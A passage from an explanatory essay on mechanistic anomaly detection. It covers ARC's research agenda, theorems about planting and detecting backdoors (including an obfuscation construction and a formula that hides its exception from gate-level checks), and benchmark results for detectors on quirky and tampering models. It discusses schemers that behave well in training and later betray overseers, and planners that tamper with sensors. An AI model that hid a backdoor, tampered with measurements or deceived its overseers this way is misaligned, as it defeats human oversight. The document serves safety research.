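Wu and colleagues tested the method on networks 256 neurons wide, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the right answer. With the same computation, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 on networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling, although the theory predicts they would beat sampling again on wider networks.

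The method did especially well on rare events, which matter most for catching a betrayal. Its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. That many samples would usually include no such event.

However, these networks had random weights, and their inputs were drawn from a bell curve. A random network has learned nothing, so it has no structure to explain. ARC's newer plan, described in a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, allows the explanation of a random network to be empty. The results therefore show that the estimating algorithm can work, but they don't test whether anyone can find the explanation that MAD needs. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem, along with inputs that developers know only through examples. They used their method to train a network 8 neurons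 wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees cover only random weights. ARC has also started a public contest with AIcrowd, but it too is about estimates for random MLPs.

Work on the explanations is at a much earlier stage. In a 2026 account of ARC's research, an ARC researcher writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and using it to correct an estimate. The researcher would regard continued failure as "a huge red flag". ARC wants to track this structure during training because most cryptographers believe that a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis reveals more than its inputs and outputs. Matolcsi points out that if a company keeps adapting a model it trained years earlier, ARC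 will have missed the training it needed to watch, and the company might have to train a new model from scratch.

Matolcsi's greatest concern is about facts that have no explanation inside the model. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so an explanation of its behaviour has to take that pattern as given. But if an explanation may also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, that assumption has the same fault as the term "the camera feed shows a diamond". It covers everything on the trusted set without explaining why. Matolcsi didn't see how to decide which facts an explanation may take as given.

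The 2026 reply says that ARC can prefer simple facts instead of drawing a line. The "Obama" pattern takes up a tiny part of a model's parameters, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated a fact as the model itself, so a method that looks for the simplest set of facts should not assume it. This is reasonable for a model whose good behaviour comes from elaborate internal planning, but it remains untested. ARC can't yet explain networks in purely computational settings, such as a Python interpreter, but the reply says that ARC could test the idea fairly quickly once it can.

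In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training, and he gives this less than even odds. He writes that nobody can yet predict how often GPT-5.6 will solve simple random maths problems from an analysis of how it works, and that the only way to find out is to run it. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

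Even if both bets succeeded, researchers would still have to work out the detector. An explanation of why a model does well on average doesn't by itself show how much each reason contributed to a single output, which the 2022 procedure needs to calculate a score. The ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned the hope behind MAD into a precise mathematical conjecture, and can't say how it would work, although many colleagues remain optimistic.

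## Whether a network's mechanisms have clear boundaries

To calculate how much each reason contributed to an output, a detector must distinguish the reasons from one another. ARC describes a realistic model as a messy collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, and imagines a thousand of them just to explain why a camera image stays the same over time. One objection is that if many overlapping heuristics produce a behaviour, whether two outputs have "the same reason" depends on how finely someone divides the heuristics, and the network's structure may not determine which division is right.

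### How finely to divide the reasons

Whether the detector flags ordinary outputs can depend on how an analyst divides the network's mechanisms. In ARC's example, Christiano takes a billion equally common types of object permanence as given. But an analyst could also treat them as a single reason, "objects stay where they are", which accounts for all of the trusted behaviour, or sort them into 500 families that account for 0.2% each. If ε is 0.1%, the detector passes every ordinary output with the single reason or the 500 families. With the billion types, it flags every ordinary output because each type is far rarer than ε, even though the network, the trusted set and ε are the same.

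Broader families avoid these alarms, but a family that covers both undisturbed diamonds and looped camera feeds would let a theft go undetected. Defenders of MAD need a method that reliably groups harmless heuristics into common families and leaves tampering out of them, but they don't have to show that a network has one correct division. If ε is 0.1% and all the families are equally common, there must be fewer than 1,000 of them.

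### What interpretability tools find

Researchers have looked for natural units inside networks, often with sparse autoencoders. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron may help represent several. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of candidate concepts, called features, and rewrites each of the network's internal states as a combination of a few of them. The researcher chooses the dictionary's size. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), this choice is separate from the number of features in the network, which is unknown.

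The features researchers find depend on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary may have one feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, this feature splits into one for digits in base64, one for letters and one for encoded ASCII text. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues against researchers' earlier conjecture that a big enough dictionary would arrive at the network's true features. It also introduces another kind of autoencoder, which breaks down the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

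A detector that used these features as its reasons would have the same problem. Suppose base64 text accounts for 0.3% of the trusted behaviour and encoded ASCII for 0.05% (both figures are invented), with ε still at 0.1%. The detector accepts all base64 text with the small dictionary but flags encoded ASCII with the larger one, even though only the dictionary size has changed.

This is good evidence against using dictionary entries as the units for MAD, but weaker evidence that a network's mechanisms have no clear boundaries. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), dictionary learning can't avoid splitting hierarchies, because it assumes that every internal state is a sum of a few parts. The base64 feature could therefore split even in a network that represents base64 as one category with three subtypes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading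 a sparse autoencoder's output as the network's unique set of features.

Features also aren't mechanisms, because a feature describes what a network represents at one point in its computation, while a mechanism includes how that representation affects the output. ARC hopes to get its units from the connections that an explanation uses. Those units may be more stable than dictionary entries, but ARC would need to explain a trained network to find out.

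### Distinct mechanisms that no test can separate

Even if the boundary between two mechanisms were clear, a detector would fail if no practical computation could tell which one had produced a given output. In the comments on ARC's post, Christiano conjectured that whenever a circuit can output 1 through two clearly distinct mechanisms, some efficient algorithm can tell which one was responsible. This would rule out the problem, and he asked for counterexamples.

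The principle is obviously true of a circuit that outputs 1 when either A or B is true, since an algorithm can check A and B separately. It also holds in this example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. Someone fills a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells in the middle of a much larger grid and runs the game for a million steps. The output is 1 if any cell on the right-hand edge is ever alive. When the output is 1, the cause is nearly always a glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally, reaching the edge. Much more rarely, it is something else, such as a larger travelling pattern called a spaceship. Anyone who looks at the grid can easily tell which it was.

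A less obvious example uses the determinant, a number calculated from a square table by adding and subtracting products of its entries. If most entries are zero, the determinant may be zero because every product contains a zero. Very rarely, some products are not zero but happen to cancel. To distinguish these cases, an algorithm can replace the non-zero entries with new random numbers. The determinant stays zero in the first case and almost certainly becomes non-zero in the second.

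The hardest example is a test for prime numbers. The Fermat test checks a number *n* by picking a random smaller number *a*, raising it to the power *n* and dividing the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, *n* passes. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail, but a few non-primes called Carmichael numbers pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, and mathematicians proved in 1994 that there are infinitely many, according to notes from Stanford. These numbers pass because of a coincidence, which for 561 is that 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, the numbers one below the prime factors of 561.

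Christiano compares this to tampering. Someone who knows only the Fermat test might search for a number that passes it and also has a property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers. That search may well produce a Carmichael number. Similarly, a planner that searches for actions predicted to show smiling people on camera might find one that tampers with the camera, even if the predictor cannot distinguish tampering from real smiles. The AI would then deceive its overseers without knowing it in any ordinary sense.

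The Miller–Rabin test is a better test for primes. It uses the fact that if *n* is prime, then of the numbers below *n*, only 1 and *n* − 1 leave a remainder of 1 when squared and divided by *n*. For example, dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves 1, as it would if 561 were prime. Halving the exponent gives 2²⁸⁰, which also leaves 1, and halving it again gives 2¹⁴⁰, which leaves 67. So 561 can't be prime, because 67 squared leaves 1 and 67 is neither 1 nor 560. According to Stanford's *Primality Tests*, any non-prime passes one round with a probability of at most 1/4, so it passes ten rounds less than once in a million tries.

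This example doesn't contradict the principle, but MAD also requires finding the distinguishing test. Mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they found efficient tests that could tell Carmichael numbers from primes, and Christiano sees no obvious way to derive a better test from the Fermat test automatically. Training might similarly produce a predictor but nothing that can detect tampering in its predictions.

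An obfuscated circuit raises the same difficulty. Suppose someone scrambles the circuit that checks A or B so thoroughly that nobody can follow it. An efficient test still exists (unscrambling the circuit and checking A and B), but someone with only the scrambled version can't find it. Christiano therefore suggested a stronger principle, that specifying the test never takes much more information than specifying the circuit. The scrambled circuit satisfies this because it already contains the secret key for unscrambling it. He argues that a training process able to find such a circuit could also find the test.

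In December 2022, Christiano estimated about a 20% chance that some formal version of the principle is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. He knew of no counterexample but considered this weak evidence, because the claim covers every possible circuit and nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to judge a proposed counterexample.

MAD could have a better than 20% chance of working in practice. A counterexample might involve exotic mathematics, whereas a model that plans a complicated theft probably represents cameras and robbers in detail. If no efficient algorithm could recognise tampering, the problem would also affect other approaches, since people couldn't recognise it by reading the model's internals and no training method could teach a model to report it.

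### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned part of this question into mathematics. They define a game in which an attacker plants a backdoor in a function that outputs 0 or 1, and a defender tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from some class of functions.
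2. Chance selects the trigger *x\** from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** from the same class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, with equal probability, and must determine which.

Here ε measures how rarely the backdoor changes the function's behaviour, not the share of bad reasons in a trusted set. The defender gets a complete description of the function and can test it on random inputs. The attacker must choose *f* before learning the trigger. Otherwise, it could choose a function with an odd output on the trigger and "backdoor" it by removing the oddity, which would make the backdoored function look just like a normal one.

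Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power has, at best, a 1 − Θ(*d*ε) chance of winning, or 1/2 if that is higher, since it can always guess. Θ means "up to a constant factor", and *d* is the class's VC dimension, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The defender can be nearly certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. If *d* is a million, the backdoor has to affect far fewer than one input in a million.

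A rarer backdoor is easier to catch because a function with a very rare exception has to be strange compared with others in its class. To exploit this, the defender runs the function on a small random sample of inputs, which probably includes none whose output the backdoor changed, and uses the results to predict the output on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual output, the defender reports a backdoor.

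In its exact form, this procedure takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast version exists for any class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn from random examples. The converse is false, at least in an idealised model where programs can consult a shared random function, because some class of functions in that model can be defended quickly but not learned quickly.

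The negative result concerns all circuits of polynomial size, meaning circuits whose number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. It relies on the cryptographic assumptions that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that an efficient program can scramble circuits so that no fast algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits with the same behaviour. If both assumptions hold, no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

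In the proof, the attacker starts with a scrambled circuit whose outputs look random. It removes from the circuit's secret key the information needed to calculate the output for the trigger, hardcodes the opposite output, and scrambles the result. The defender can't tell that this output is wrong, because the correct one would look just as random, and the scrambling hides the hardcoded exception. Before scrambling, the exception was a clearly separate mechanism, so a clear boundary doesn't guarantee that a fast detector can find a mechanism.

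### A defence that examines the mechanism

One result in the same paper is closer to the goal of MAD. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no checks to the bits of an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. When inputs are uniformly random, a defender can catch a backdoor in a tree of moderate size just by counting the checks. This takes no longer than running the tree once and requires no test inputs.

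To see why, suppose each tree has 1,000 leaves and the backdoor changes the output on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. The original and backdoored trees disagree on the trigger, so they also disagree on every other input that follows the same path through each tree. For that group of inputs to be so rare, the two paths must contain at least 60 questions between them, so at least one path has 30 or more. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million follows a path that long. The attacker chose the original tree without knowing the random trigger, so the long path almost certainly belongs to the backdoored tree.

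Christiano and colleagues hoped for similar defences in other classes, such as formulas built from AND and OR gates. A defender might check whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. But Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. The original formula outputs 1 when the last two input bits are both 1. The backdoored version also outputs 1 when every bit except the last is 1.

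The obvious way to write the backdoored formula is as two parts joined by OR. With 30 bits, the part containing the backdoor would be active on about one random input in 540 million, so the defender would notice when it switched on. Read's version computes the same function but spreads the exception across the whole formula. On random inputs, every gate receives each possible combination of input values at least one-eighth of the time, so no gate does anything unusual when the trigger arrives.

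The two formulas are a precise example of the objection about boundaries, because they behave identically but only one has a separate part for the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender could rewrite a formula before checking it. A detector for neural networks might likewise need to rewrite the network first, rather than just look for unusually active neurons or layers.

### What the theorems imply for trained networks

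These theorems are about an attacker who deliberately plants a backdoor, but nobody plants the betrayal in a scheming model. In the analogy drawn by ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, *f* is a fully cooperative model, *f\** is a schemer that behaves the same way on almost all training inputs, and *x\** is an input on which *f\** turns against its developers. The paper acknowledges that the results apply to scheming only as far as the analogy holds.

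The analogy is weakest on the trigger, which the positive results require to be random, because a schemer's trigger comes from its architecture and training data. The voting defence learns replacement functions from the suspect model's behaviour. If training produced a schemer the first time, it may produce replacements that betray their developers on the same input, and the majority vote would then select the bad output. A defence that examines the mechanism doesn't have this weakness, because it could recognise the computation the model uses to conclude that it is no longer in training. Christiano and colleagues say they have too few examples of such defences.

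The impossibility result also covers only the worst case over all circuits, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic construction in the proof. A trained network could still be obfuscated in a looser sense, which is plausible given how hard researchers find it to reverse-engineer networks. But developers also have the training data and can watch the whole training process. In the proof, a defender with the original key could easily detect the trigger, and a record of training might help developers in the same way. ARC's newer plan to track structure as a network learns relies on this access.

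If the cryptographic assumptions hold, nobody can build a fast detector that works on every possible network by examining only the network's weights. That counts heavily against the kind of worst-case guarantee that ARC originally wanted, but it doesn't show that detectors must fail on the networks companies actually train.

### Whether the usual explanation could survive a theft

Ramana Kumar and Vikrant Varma raised a different doubt in their comments on ARC's post. Kumar distinguished two explanations for why a model predicts a diamond on camera. The first, about the world, is that the diamond is in the vault, the cameras work and the model predicts accurately. The second, about the network, is that certain circuits turn inputs like these into pictures of a diamond. Both are correct on trusted inputs, but MAD uses only the second.

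Kumar worried that the explanation of the network might still be correct after a theft. The circuits that seemed to track object permanence might have done so only on inputs like the trusted ones. Or the model might have its own concept of a diamond, which people would reject if they understood it. Varma imagined a robber who exploits the difference between the model's concept of object permanence and ours.

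Christiano first replied that an explanation can cover both the trusted examples and the theft without doing harm, because the detector takes the lowest score and so needs only one other explanation that covers the trusted examples but not the theft. He then asked what would physically be happening. If the robber has installed a fake and the model correctly predicts an unchanged picture, which circuits would handle both a real diamond and the fake? If instead the model is mistaken and the diamond won't appear on camera, developers can train it on the correct footage. He said that he couldn't find a case in which the approach failed, and that he would accept one that relied on invented physics.

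Neither critic made a detailed case in that exchange, so Christiano's position is stronger on the evidence they gave. But Carmichael numbers show that Kumar's worry is coherent. The Fermat test performs the same steps on 561 as on the prime number 563, and no part of it is active only for 561, so a detector that looked for such a part would find nothing. It is an open question whether a model that predicts the physical world could ever work this way.

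Kumar also argued that the approach is unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a model that correctly predicts that the diamond will look safe and knows that it isn't, while the usual explanation for the prediction still applies. He thought the last two conditions contradicted each other because ARC seemed to define "knowing" about a theft as having a different explanation for the prediction, which would mean that ARC had solved the problem only by definition.

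Christiano replied that the plan could fail in ordinary ways. For example, ARC might never find a suitable definition of explanation, or there might be so many sub-explanations that false alarms become unavoidable. He also described a counterexample researchers could look for that doesn't rely on the word "know". It would be a plausible case in which training produces a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors, but no explanation distinguishes this from normal behaviour. Once ARC had a working method, anyone could test it on backdoors and simulated tampering.

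Describing a counterexample without the word "know" answers Kumar's charge in principle, because the description specifies what failure would look like. In practice, Kumar still has a point, because showing that no explanation distinguishes two cases requires a definition of "explanation", which ARC hasn't finished developing. Christiano partly conceded this when he compared the approach to a three-step plan whose last step is hard to judge without knowing how the first turned out.

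### Whether a schemer betrays its overseers for the usual reason

How we divide a network's mechanisms matters most for scheming. Matolcsi objected that a schemer behaves well and later betrays its overseers for the same reason, to gain power. Varma suggested that deceptive reasoning might influence every output during training, perhaps because the model had read ARC's post, in which case it would be part of the usual explanation from the start.

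Christiano replied with a procedure for a model that considers, on each input, whether to tell the truth or turn on its overseers, and that decides to tell the truth on every trusted input. A sub-explanation can leave out this deliberation and fix the decision at "tell the truth". This makes no difference on the trusted set, so the sub-explanation accounts for all of the trusted behaviour and qualifies for any value of ε. If the model later decides to lie and reports that the diamond is safe, the sub-explanation doesn't account for that report, so the detector flags it.

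This is also a good answer to Matolcsi. Even if "it acts to gain power" explains both the honesty and the betrayal, the detector needs only one qualifying explanation that doesn't cover the betrayal.

The answer works only if the detector can isolate the decision. If the decision is spread over many heuristics that the model also uses for ordinary tasks, such as judging how carefully a user will check a response, holding them all constant would change the model's normal outputs. If this left 3% of the trusted behaviour unexplained and ε were 1%, the sub-explanation wouldn't qualify and the detector could miss the betrayal. The same could happen if the model had already deceived its overseers in 3% of the trusted examples, because the decision would not have been constant across them.

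Like Xu's rule of flagging any constant that changes, the procedure can cause false alarms. In the example of a takeover planned for day 50, "it is before day 50" was true throughout the 40 days of training, but so was "it is before day 41". A detector that uses the first statement raises its first alarm on day 50, while one that uses the second raises an alarm every day after training ends. An explanation based on what the network computes would avoid the second statement, because this model checks only whether it is before day 50. But a large model probably computes many harmless things that never varied in training, such as the list of available tools, and these could still cause false alarms if they change in deployment.

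Filan pressed Xu on this problem in their interview. Xu had suggested that an AI journalist covering an unexpected coup does nothing anomalous if it keeps reporting what it sees, but that inventing events would be anomalous. Filan asked about an AI that commands the army facing the coup and has to think about a problem it has never considered. That AI may still be applying the same general principles of reasoning. But described that generally, a schemer is also doing the same thing all along, because it is always waiting for a chance to take over.

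Xu called this "an extremely valid objection" and gave his own version. A meteor is heading for Earth, and people want their AI to do something unprecedented to deflect it. A different AI sees that everyone is distracted and starts a rebellion. Christiano's procedure could catch the rebellion, because the second AI's decision to cooperate has changed. But it could also flag the deflection, because the first AI is responding to a threat that no trusted example contained. To flag only the rebellion, developers would have to know which part of the network represents the decision to cooperate, and MAD was meant to work without that knowledge.

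## What existing detectors catch and miss

Nobody can yet calculate how much each reason contributed to a language model's output, so researchers have built detectors that make a simpler comparison. These detectors take a set of measurements while the model processes trusted examples, take the same measurements for a new input, and score how much the results differ. The main choice is what to measure.

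### What the detectors record

Most detectors use activations, the values that a network computes at each layer as it processes an input. The usual method fits a Gaussian, which is a bell curve in many dimensions, to the activations on the trusted set. If *μ* is the average of those activations and *Σ* is their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary together, a new input with activations *x* gets a score equal to its Mahalanobis distance:

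*d(x)* = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

With a single activation, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average, as in Xu's widget factory. With several, the formula also accounts for correlations between them. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the trusted set, with a correlation of 0.9. An input that gives them the values 2 and 2 has a distance of about 2.1. An input that gives them 2 and −2 has a distance of about 8.9, because the activations nearly always rise and fall together and here they have moved in opposite directions.

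This method needs no examples of bad behaviour. But the formula doesn't account for whether an activation affected the output, so a harmless new topic can score as high as a backdoor.

Activations can also be scored by reconstruction error. Researchers train an autoencoder, a small network that compresses activations into a few numbers and then rebuilds them, using only trusted examples. It learns the patterns common in those examples, so it should rebuild activations that don't follow them less accurately, and the size of the error is the anomaly score. An autoencoder can learn more complicated patterns than a Gaussian can, but neither measures whether an activation affected the output.

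Attribution-based features are meant to fix this by recording effects. For each attention head, a component that moves information between words, a detector can estimate how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if the head produced its average output instead of its actual one. Rerunning the model for every head would be slow, so attribution patching multiplies the change in the head's output by the sensitivity of the answer to that output. If the output is 3 units above average and each unit adds 0.2 to the preference for "Yes", the estimated effect is 0.6. The detector then scores the list of estimates for all the heads, for example by its Mahalanobis distance. This is closer to ARC's idea of a reason, but one number per head is a very crude explanation.

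Influence functions come from statistics, where they estimate how much one data point affects a fitted model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses them to check whether a model relies on the same weights for a new input as for trusted ones. The method doesn't use activations.

### Alice and Bob

To test a detector, researchers need a model that is known to behave anomalously on certain inputs. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, made 96 of them by fine-tuning eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 tasks. The models answer questions that have two possible answers, correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and by a faulty rule if it mentions Bob. When a question asks whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere, for instance, Bob's rule is to say yes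 if it is east of Greenwich. For Tokyo, this rule gives the right answer, so the answer alone doesn't reveal which rule the model used.

Mallen and Belrose used only Alice's easy questions to train simple classifiers, called probes, that predict the model's answer from the activations at each layer. They combined the probes' outputs into one list of numbers and calculated its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted examples. The detector had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. It had seen only easy questions, so it also had to accept Alice's harder ones as normal, which is a modest test of benign novelty.

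The best version had an average AUROC of 0.94. It scored 1 or almost 1 on the arithmetic tasks but only 0.78 on science questions. The average leaves out a task about city populations, because every easy example in it had the same answer.

However, a detector could get a perfect score just by noticing that the prompt doesn't contain the word "Alice". In a later research update, researchers at EleutherAI, where Mallen and Belrose built these models, made this shortcut harder to use by replacing the two names with two groups of names. The trusted examples used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used twelve others. On Mistral 7B, the best detector fitted only to trusted data now averaged 0.87.

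The average rose to 0.94 when a detector could also study the whole batch of test inputs, without labels. This "offline" setting is easier because all of Bob's answers come from one faulty strategy per task, so they can form a cluster. EleutherAI notes that the advantage may disappear if each anomaly is a new type. Studying the batch would also not help against a single catastrophic betrayal.

Different features failed on different tasks. In judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.57 with activations, barely above chance, and 0.91 with attribution features. No method was reliable on science questions or on judging the sentiment of reviews.

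The researchers also used known Bob examples to look for the part of the network that switches between the two personas. On several tasks, a connection between two of the last layers seemed to play a large role in the switch. Their attribution features covered only attention heads, so those features couldn't have picked up this connection. Developers looking for an unknown anomaly would have no such examples.

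In a separate test, the researchers tried to detect adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The Mahalanobis distance scored about 0.8 on a standard image classifier but did no better than chance on one trained to resist such images, where an attribution-based detector did only slightly better.

### Measurements that all look good

The quirky models give wrong answers, but they don't tamper with anything. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, came closer to ARC's original problem. Working at Redwood Research, they built four datasets in which every measurement can look good even though the outcome is bad:

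- **Diamond in a vault.** Short Python programs simulate a robber and a protector acting on a vault. Three checks measure the shine and hardness of its contents and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. The robber may leave a rock as hard as the diamond, while other code fakes the remaining checks.
- **Generated stories.** GPT-4 writes stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may forge the evidence instead. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by looking at the bank's website, phoning the bank and analysing the transactions.
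- **Text properties.** A set of rules determines how to rewrite a text. If the text meets a certain condition, the rewrite should gain three properties, such as a reference to a film. Other rules can add the same properties when the condition isn't met.
- **Function correctness.** A program may pass all its tests and still be wrong.

Roger and colleagues trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements, then searched the models' activations for signs that good measurements were fake. Their trusted sets contained only simple cases in which tampering couldn't succeed.

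One of their probes works much like an anomaly detector. It learns to separate trusted examples with good measurements from untrusted ones, which should expose the fakes if they look least like the trusted examples. Another probe learns from cases where the measurements disagree, which suggests that someone tampered with only some of them. The researchers also tried fine-tuning methods that help a model generalise correctly beyond its trusted data.

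The probe that learned from disagreements did best on the stories and the text properties, but was far from perfect on both. On the stories, some of the simple baselines had an AUROC well below 0.5, so they tended to rate fakes as more genuine than real successes. Four techniques beat the baselines on the diamond task. According to the paper's text, none of the four came close to a classifier trained on the true answers, but according to a summary table, all of them did.

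No technique did well on function correctness, which Roger and colleagues consider the task closest to one that developers will soon face. Detectors can only extract information about tampering that the model has, and the model may have had too little on this task. It predicted individual test results with an AUROC of only 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the individual diamond checks.

These methods also had plenty of tampering to learn from. Successful fakes made up roughly 2% to 13% of the training examples, depending on the task, although nobody labelled them as fakes. If a deployed system tampered once in a million outputs, these methods would have far less to learn from.

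### Many methods, the same failures

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), by David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose, compares a much wider range of detectors on the many-name version of the quirky tasks. Johnston and colleagues used Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Their trusted examples came from the easiest quarter of the questions, while their test examples came from the hardest quarter and used names the detector hadn't seen.

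They tried the following features:

- activations;
- attribution effects, under several ways of replacing a component's output;
- "probe shift", which estimates how much less accurately a probe would predict the model's answer after changes to earlier layers;
- features from sparse autoencoders trained on the original model;
- the output of a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes activations into a simpler distribution;
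- the score from a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements;
- the change in the model's answer when the prompt suggests one and repeats the question.

They turned these features into scores using the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a new point is with how isolated its nearest trusted neighbours are. For sparse autoencoders, they also counted the features active on the new input but never on the trusted set. The misconception probe and the rephrasing test provided scores directly.

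Among detectors that saw only trusted data, probe shift with the local outlier factor had the best average on Mistral, at 0.85, and activations with the local outlier factor had the best on Llama, at 0.76. On Mistral, the misconception probe averaged 0.64 and rephrasing averaged 0.51. In the offline setting, a method that looks for directions in which the test data vary unusually averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama.

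These averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the AUROC by task for detectors that saw only trusted data.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City population | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentence inference | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Review sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
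| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Some of the scores are low because there was no anomaly to detect. On sentence inference, science questions and hemispheres, Llama never learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the test questions. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but their tables include several. Llama did learn the difference for city populations and review sentiment, but the best detectors missed many of those anomalies, scoring only 0.58 and 0.74.

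Some of the high scores are doubtful too. Mistral barely learned to behave differently for Bob on modular addition, yet the best detector scored almost 1. The detector may have been detecting the type of name in the prompt rather than a different way of reaching the answer.

A change in the data can interfere with detection, as it did on the science questions. The answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Johnston and colleagues hadn't intended this, but kept the task to see how the detectors would perform. The detectors averaged 0.52 on Mistral. The population task had a similar reversal for Alice's questions, but Mistral's detectors averaged 0.91 on it, so a change in the answers doesn't always prevent detection.

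Different methods mostly had the same successes and failures. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with the count of new sparse autoencoder features, so expressing activations in supposedly more natural units made little difference. Attribution-based detectors were less correlated, at 0.60, but simply combining them with activations didn't improve the results.

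The activation-based detectors generally did well when Alice's and Bob's examples formed well-separated clusters, and none did well when the clusters overlapped heavily. A betrayal that relies on most of the same activations as ordinary work could therefore be hard for them to detect.

Two models aren't enough to establish whether detection gets harder as models improve. Llama's lower scores are some evidence that it does, which would be worrying, but an earlier experiment by other researchers found the opposite. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and tests.

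### Perturbing the weights

Keenan and colleagues start from the idea that two inputs share a mechanism if small changes to the model's weights affect both in the same way. Suppose an image classifier recognises aircraft partly by their wings. Weakening its wing detector will make it less confident about ordinary photographs of aircraft. But if the classifier labels an image an aircraft because a checkerboard pattern triggers a backdoor, its confidence in that label will depend on other weights, so different weight changes will affect it.

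The classical formula for influence requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which is impractical for a large network. Keenan and colleagues adapt a sampling method that avoids this:

1. Split the trusted examples into one group that guides the changes to the weights and another for comparison.
2. Starting from the trained weights, make a long series of small random changes. Each step also pulls the weights back towards their original values and towards good performance on the first group.
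3. After each step, record the model's loss on every comparison example and on the new input. Nobody has to know the correct answer for the new input, because its loss measures how unlikely the model now finds the answer it originally gave.
4. Measure how closely the new input's losses follow those of the comparison examples, and flag the input if the connection is weak.

The score is

Det(*x*) = Agg over *zᵢ* in *D* of Cov[ℓ(*zᵢ*; *w*), ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*)]

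where *D* is the comparison group, *w* is the changing set of weights, ℓ is the loss and *ŷ* is the model's original answer. Cov is the covariance across all the steps, and Agg combines the results for all the comparison examples, for instance by averaging them. In practice, Keenan and colleagues usually replace covariance with correlation, because the losses on anomalous inputs tend to swing more widely and this distorts the covariance. For images, one variant averages the correlations within each class and takes the highest average, since a normal image should resemble at least one class.

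They also explain why this should work on backdoors. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, or ordinary testing would reveal it, so it should depend mainly on changes to the weights that have little effect on trusted examples. In a tiny classifier with about 12,500 weights, where they could check this directly, 208 directions of change accounted for 90% of the sensitivity of normal images, compared with 1,605 for backdoored images. They caution that larger networks may differ.

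This argument works for a backdoor that stays idle until its trigger appears. It is less convincing for the schemer in Christiano's reply to Varma, a model that considers on every input whether to betray its overseers. The betrayal could rely on many of the same weights as the honest answers, so the losses might move together. None of the experiments tested such a model.

### Results on images and language

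For images, Keenan and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public collection of classifiers with planted backdoors. They covered seven kinds of attack and four datasets. Their measure is the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

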